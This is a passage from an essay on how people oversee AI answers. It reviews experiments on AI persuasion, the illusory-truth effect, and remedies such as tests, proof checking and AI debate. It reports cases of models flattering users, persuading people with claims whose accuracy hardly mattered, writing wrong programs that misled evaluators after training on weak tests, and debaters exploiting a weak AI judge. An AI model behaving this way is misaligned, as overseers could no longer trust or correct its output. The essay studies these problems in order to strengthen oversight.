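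Something similar has happened in a widely used product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour, but they are more doubtful that feedback from paid annotators, which standard RLHF uses, has done the same.

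### Can AI out-persuade experts?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had strong incentives to persuade. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points the AI systems moved them.

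| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The last row compares the debaters with AI in the second experiment only. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

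In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on the attitudes of participants who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. But overseers often decide within minutes whether to accept an answer, so a temporary effect could be enough to mislead them.

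### Ease or information?

The AI systems averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to a similar length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and they made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

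Ease of reading is an unlikely explanation here too, since the longer messages persuaded people more. Confident wording does not explain the AI systems' lead either. They used fewer hedges than the human persuaders but also fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for both did not reduce their lead.

The amount of information fits the results better. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But that figure is a correlation between few group averages, and the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show that the number of claims alone made the difference.

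Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found the same pattern with 76,977 participants and 19 models. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes similar results from the United States, Canada and Poland, where AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts.

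Information is a better reason than ease for changing one's mind, but only if people can judge it, and participants in the 2026 experiments mostly could not. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally related to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That cue would be much like fluency, since a partner can make many arguments whether or not the claims in them are true. But people may also have weighed each claim separately, or found one among the many that mattered to them.

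### Selecting replies for persuasion

One procedure in the 2025 experiments was similar to the illustration with 100 answers. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, a system wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one.

In open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In models that their developers had already trained extensively, it raised persuasion by only 0.6 points on average. Those models' replies may have been too similar for the selection to make much difference.

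Accuracy fell although the reward model had learned only to predict persuasion. In another condition, the researchers told a model to use invented information, which made its claims less accurate but did not make it significantly more persuasive. They take this as some evidence that the inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasive replies, which is what selection without intent would produce. The accuracy losses in this study were modest, unlike those in the shopping experiment, so selection for persuasion does not always destroy accuracy.

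### Objections

An AI system can persuade people without deceiving them. A correct answer with good evidence ought to persuade, and about 81% of the AI systems' claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. The persuasion experiments also measured opinions about policy, which have no agreed right answer, so they don't show that AI can talk an overseer into approving a faulty program. But the exploitation argument requires only that persuasiveness depend too little on accuracy, and the participants' failure to distinguish true claims from false ones supports this. It is still unknown whether specialists would be better at judging claims in their own field.

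Overseers can also use tests instead of impressions. Where good tests exist, this is the strongest reply to the argument, because approval then depends mainly on quality. Shapira and colleagues make the related point that in training, a reward from a proof checker or a correct set of tests should favour right answers. But much depends on the tests. In the programming experiment, a model trained on two simple tests wrote programs that misled evaluators who relied on a few more simple tests, while rewarding it for passing the full set made its wrong programs much less misleading. Many questions that overseers face, such as whether a long-term plan is wise, have no quick test.

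No experiment has tested a superhuman system of the kind the argument describes. The AI systems in the 2026 experiments out-persuaded experts, but only in text conversations and not while experts were checking the systems' work. The small models in the evaluation experiment were less capable than people with enough time, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. Testing a more capable system would require problems whose answers the researchers could verify but the overseers could not.

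Greater capability could change the result in either direction. A system that is right 99% of the time gives an overseer few errors to accept, even if she approves everything. The illustration leaves out this effect because it covers only how much selection improves an answer, not how good the answers were to begin with. But a more capable system might also make more convincing errors, and we can't tell from the experiments on small models which effect would be larger.

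## What makes judgement depend less on ease?

Repetition influences people much less if they judge whether a claim is true when they first read it. If they learn at that point that the claim is false, repetition can even lower their belief in it. Most of the evidence for both findings comes from experiments with trivia. The evidence is weaker for remedies meant to help people judge AI answers, except where a test can replace the person's impression.

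### Judging truth at first reading

In their meta-analysis, Ye and colleagues put the average effect of one repetition at 0.37. They also compared studies that handled the first reading differently. Each g in the table is the effect of repetition under the condition listed. A value near zero means people found repeated and new statements about equally true, and a negative value means they found the repeated ones less true.

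| At the first reading | Remaining effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| People judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 | 78 |
| People did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 213 |
| People only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
| A cue marked the statement as false | −0.18 | 40 |
| A cue marked the statement as true | 0.70 | 33 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 287 |
| General warning that some statements were false | 0.34 | 163 |
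| No general warning | 0.44 | 41 |

These comparisons are between studies that also differ in other ways. But when Ye and colleagues controlled for the other recorded features, judging truth at first reading still lowered the effect, by 0.32 compared with an unrelated task and by 0.46 compared with passive reading. They suggest that people who ask themselves whether a claim is true recall what they know about it, and so rely less on ease. Wanting to be right does not seem to be enough, since the effect persists when experimenters pay people for accuracy.

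The benefit may not last. Ye and colleagues report that it appears mainly when the test follows soon after the first reading, and disappears after about two days. They excluded studies designed to test a remedy, so the table shows how the effect varies across ordinary procedures, not how well a planned intervention works.

### An experiment with advertising claims

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, studied reading and judging in two large online experiments. They used claims about products from invented brands, for example that the nutrients in one product help reduce tiredness. Each participant saw 60 claims, one at a time, for at least five seconds each. Labels marked some claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies, and a fifth of the claims had no label. For half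 the participants, 60% of the claims were labelled as advertising and 20% as study results. For the other half, these proportions were reversed.

Participants then solved ten simple sums, which took about 50 seconds, and rated the 60 claims along with 60 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

In the first experiment, 527 people first read the claims without rating them, and later rated repeated claims truer than new ones. The test statistics imply an average gap of about 0.54 standard deviations. This uses the standard deviation of people's individual gaps, so the figure is not comparable with g. In the second experiment, 519 other people rated the truth of each claim as they first read it. The later gap between repeated and new claims was about 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

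Bell and colleagues ran the reading and judging conditions as separate experiments, so they did not assign people to them at random. But they recruited both groups in the same way and used the same claims, so the task is the most likely reason for such a large difference.

The labels had little effect. People who had only read the claims later rated those labelled as advertising about as true as the rest, while people who had judged the claims rated the advertising as slightly less true. The proportion of advertising made no reliable difference in either experiment, so even when most of what people had read came from a biased source, they did not give repetition less weight.

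Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a claim sometimes remember their verdict and later rely on it instead of on how easy the claim is to process. If so, a wrong first verdict could persist too. The experiments can't show whether early judgement makes people more accurate, because the claims were about invented brands and had no right answers.

### Labels, warnings and feedback

Some ways of marking a claim as false work much better than others. The table gives estimates from the *Supplementary Information* (2026) by Ye, Attali and colleagues.

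| How people learned that a statement was false | Remaining effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| A "false" label | 0.27 | 5 |
| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | 10 |
| An unreliable source | −0.21 | 16 |
| Correction straight after the statement | −0.58 | 2 |
| Correction after the whole list | −0.90 | 7 |

"False" labels made no reliable difference to the effect, though this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five effect sizes. The main article gives a figure of 0.04 for these labels, which according to the supplement is the change compared with having no cue, not the size of the effect that remains. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier finding that explicit labels such as "false" eliminated the effect, while labels saying that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact.

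Corrections have the largest effects, but they require someone to already know which claims are false. They are therefore useful against known misinformation but much less useful to an overseer trying to find out whether a new answer is wrong.

General warnings don't require that knowledge, but in the meta-analysis they made no reliable difference, whether people received them before the first reading or before the test. However, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, found that people who expected to encounter falsehoods showed a smaller illusory truth effect, as long as the warning came before the first reading.

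The experiment by Jalbert and colleagues is the better evidence because it tested warnings directly. Ye and colleagues could not tell, for 162 of their 366 effect sizes, whether participants had been warned before the first reading. Many participants were also judging truth during that reading, so a warning may have added little. Still, simple warnings did not reduce false insights either, so they are not a dependable safeguard.

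A warning can also do harm by making people doubt everything. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news (d = 1.12), but they were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). People therefore already tend to be too sceptical of news.

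Suppose 80 of an AI system's 100 answers are right, and an overseer accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. She makes the correct decision 82 times. If a warning makes her 20 percentage points less likely to accept each answer, right or wrong, she makes the correct decision 70 times. If an aid instead lowers only her acceptance of wrong answers, from 50% to 30%, she makes the correct decision 86 times.

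### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who works out her own answer first can compare it with the system's. Suppose a system gets 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, she gets 70% right on her own, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions out of 100, and those will include seven of the system's ten errors. She can therefore find most of the errors by checking about a third of the answers. If she reads the system's answer first and adopts it, she will have no disagreements to check.

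The calculation assumes that their errors are independent. If the same wrong answer tempts both of them, as 10 cents might, they will agree on it. The trivia experiments by Beucler and colleagues also showed that committing to an answer doesn't by itself make people reason better.

Researchers have tested several remedies for overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists having people decide first, delaying the AI's recommendation and showing how certain the AI is. It states that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that efforts to reduce overreliance have worked, but have often made systems harder to use and users less satisfied. It adds that most studies have used multiple-choice decisions, so the results may not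 extend to an overseer reviewing a long plan or report.

Forced reflection also costs time. If a pause takes t seconds per answer, a share e of the answers is wrong, and the pause leads the overseer to catch an additional share c of those errors, then

time per additional error caught = t / (e × c)

Suppose an overseer pauses for 30 seconds on every answer and catches an additional 20% of the errors as a result. Each additional error caught takes 25 minutes of pausing if 10% of answers are wrong, and more than four hours if only 1% are. Pausing on every answer is therefore harder to justify as systems improve, unless the errors are very serious. Pausing only when the overseer and the system disagree would take less time.

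Marking uncertainty can also direct a reader's attention. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), uncertainty messages have helped people identify unreliable advice and think more carefully. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites the finding that people rely less on wrong answers that begin with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the exact phrasing matters. These messages help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

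*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that make an answer take less effort to verify from cues that make it seem more authoritative or complete. A link to a source can reduce the effort of checking, provided the overseer opens it, but a longer explanation may only make the answer seem more authoritative or complete.

With feedback on a system's past accuracy, an overseer can judge how far to trust the system on average. If it has been right 75% of the time on similar questions, she can score 75% by accepting every answer. To do better, she needs to tell which answers are wrong, and she can't do that from an overall score.

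People who research an answer themselves can still become more confident in a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance brought no overall advantage. Participants knew that the model was usually right, which may have inclined them to look for confirmation.

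### Tests and observed outcomes

A test can show that an answer is wrong, however convincing it seems. For example, someone reading a program may approve of it because the code is tidy, then run it and find that it returns the wrong total.

The strength of a test depends on how many errors it can detect. If a wrong program has a 10% chance of failing any one test, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests will expose it is

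1 − 0.9ⁿ

Two tests expose the error 19% of the time, and 34 tests expose it 97%. But tests that resemble those used in training may miss the errors that remain, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, so an overseer needs different tests. She also has to decide what to test, and an easy-to-read program may leave her too confident to think of unusual cases.

Forecasts and advice can be tested against what happens afterwards. If a system makes 300 independent predictions of the same kind and all come true, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This is good evidence about similar predictions but weaker evidence about an unusual one. Outcomes can also arrive too late. For example, an overseer who must approve a ten-year plan today can't wait to see how it turns out.

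### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics allows a stricter check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and many of the proofs came with a Lean version.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. The user must write the definitions, the claim and the steps of the proof in a formal language. Lean then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and rules (Exame, *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada*, 2026). Confident wording and elegant style do not affect the result.

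Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a formal version by then. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a well-written argument, but Lean would reject any step that the error made invalid.

Lean can't tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. In the bat-and-ball problem, if the ball costs x cents, the correct equation is

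x + (x + 100) = 110

and Lean will accept a proof that x is 5. But someone who reads "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "costs $1.00" will write

x + 100 = 110

and Lean will accept a proof that x is 10. The proof is valid, but it answers a different question. The overseer now has only one line to check instead of a whole argument, but that line may feel right for the same reason that 10 cents does. In research mathematics, a single line can also rely on many definitions, and she would have to check those too.

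Techno-Science points out that formal checking also does not establish whether a result is new or important. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to release the work, but Exame notes that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group says people still need to understand the arguments and take responsibility for what they publish. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group sees the release as the start of a process, because mathematicians need time to fit the results into what they already know.

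### Critics and debate

Where no such check exists, a second AI system can look for flaws in the first one's answer. Its critique can turn a vague doubt into a specific claim that the overseer can examine. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. But the critiques sometimes described flaws that didn't exist, so people have to judge the critique as well as the answer.

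In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Recchia and colleagues tested a simple variant of this method with 192 people and difficult questions, of which GPT-4 answered 75% correctly. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a loss of three percentage points on its right answers would cancel a gain of nine on its wrong ones.

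Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments with 507 people. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the comparison condition, judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements.

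| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The gains for a single judge and for the weighted vote were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not significant (p = 1.0).

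The result for single judges is less impressive than the 16-point gain suggests. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than chance. The comparison was also with the judges' own earlier answers, so it doesn't show whether debate is better than accepting the answer the AI system would give if asked directly.

Other evidence suggests that debate is at least safer than a single persuasive adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. The accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a single AI adviser argued against their initial view. Judges who read debates were more accurate than those who had one adviser.

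Debate may help because both sides write well. If people judge ease by comparison, polish that the two debaters share gives the judge no reason to favour either. But one side may still sound better than the other. Suppose the arguments for the true answer are more convincing by an average of a, and the persuasiveness of each side varies independently with a standard deviation of s. If both follow bell curves, the probability that the judge chooses correctly is

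P = Φ(a / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its average. If a is 0.5 and s is 1, she is right 64% of the time. If s is 3, she is right only 55% of the time. If the truth has no advantage, she might as well guess.

The true side does not always have that advantage. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges discussed the debate, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes simulations of four oversight methods. Debate did best, but all four methods worked less well as the system being overseen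 became stronger.

Debate therefore makes the judge rely less on her impression of a single answer and more on her impression of which of two arguments is better. She can stop relying on impressions only when the debaters lead her to something she can check. In the bat-and-ball problem, a debater who defends 5 cents can ask her to add 10 cents and $1.10, which shows that the other answer makes the total too high. When there is no similar check, she has to go by which side convinces her more.
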